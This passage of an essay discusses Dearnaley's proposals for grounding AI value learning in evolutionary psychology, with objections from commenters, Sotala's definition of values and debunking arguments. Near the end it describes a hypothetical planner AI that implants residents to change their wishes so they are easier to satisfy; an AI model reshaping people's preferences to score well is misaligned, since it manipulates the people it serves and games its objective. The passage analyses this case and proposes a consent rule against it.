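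One reader thought Dearnaley was underestimating the AI. The reader argued that an aligned and very intelligent AI would see the problem coming, and could at least cure many diseases, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence and switch itself off. But on Dearnaley's argument, an AI that serves people's wishes at each moment has no reason to prefer their ancestors' wishes, so it may foresee the change and see nothing wrong with it. Both could be right, because they are imagining AIs with different goals.

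The same reader distinguished two ways values can change. A man who wants all humans to flourish, but believes that some race is less than human, may meet its members and discover his mistake. He still wants what he always wanted, but has corrected his view of who is included. If an implant removed his concern for other people, his values would change without his learning anything. A planner should welcome the first kind of change and be very suspicious of the second. But this distinction doesn't cover every case, because the depressed man's implant did him good though he learned no new fact either.

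### Grounding values in evolution

Dearnaley's first, tentative solution was to let biology decide which changes in values count. Changed values would carry weight only if people who had them could survive at least as well as before in some natural habitat, using Stone Age tools. He gives the example of people's evolved ability to stop seeing their enemies as human, which makes it easier to kill them. Engineers might edit this ability so that it worked only against groups that had dehumanised others first. He would accept this change because a tribe with the edit could still defend itself.

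Dearnaley's rule would exclude almost all values altered by an implant. He intends this, because implants could make people want practically anything. The rule doesn't exclude the people themselves. The woman with the artificial heart still counts fully, since the implant hasn't changed what she wants. The depressed man probably does too, because his implant treats an illness, and Dearnaley would discount values that result from illness. But a man whose implant lets him sense magnetic fields might no longer be able to bear living beside a substation. His distress would be real, but he wouldn't have it without the device, so a planner that followed the rule strictly would give his wish to move no weight.

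This is a biological definition applied to a person's wishes. It has the same weakness as the tissue test, because it is based on where something came from and leaves out how much it matters to the person who has it.

In a later proposal, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley defines human values as the preferences that humans evolved to have. An AI would start from evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped minds, and improve the science as it went. The definition covers only preferences that the great majority of people share. Where an evolved preference now does harm, such as the love of sugar and fat, the AI would discuss with people what they would want if they were wiser and better informed.

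A commenter observed that this last step resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal from about 2004 to aim an AI at what humanity would want after much more thought. Dearnaley mostly agreed and described his own proposal as an addition to Yudkowsky's and a foundation for it.

Another commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* raised the more serious objection that an AI taking its values from evolutionary psychology might learn tribalism. Evolution made people loyal to their own group, and concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to regard the whole species, and its pets, as the tribe. That is sensible advice, but it comes from thinking about nuclear weapons, not from evolution. This matters for cyborgs because evolution could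 well have made people suspicious of strange bodies.

Philosophers have a more general worry about using evolution as a guide. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how it bears on AI. Debunking arguments start from the claim that people have certain values because those values helped their ancestors to reproduce, which is no sign that the values are correct. Dearnaley could reply that he isn't looking for correct values, since he doesn't believe in moral facts independent of what people think and wants a target that scientists can study. But then a value's evolutionary origin can help an AI to identify it without giving the AI a reason to prefer that value to one that arose later.

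Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* offers a definition of values that doesn't depend on ancestry. It treats them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward a situation is likely to lead to. On this account, the man with the magnetic sense values living away from the substation because his brain now rates it highly, but unfortunately the residents with the blank wall value their wall for the same reason.

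These cases differ in how the change came about. The man chose his implant for his own purposes, and he can have it removed. The planner chose the residents' implants because contented residents are easier to satisfy. A designer could therefore prevent the planner from gaining any score from changes it causes in people's wishes, and require the person's informed consent for any other change. The blank wall would then score 5 in the table, and the parks would score highest.

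That rule would stop a planner from reshaping people to suit its objective, but not the slow drift that worries Dearnaley, in which each generation freely chooses a small change and the changes add up. It is not obvious that the rule should stop this drift. Many men who could vote in 1776 would have opposed votes for women, and few people today wish a machine had held their descendants to that view.
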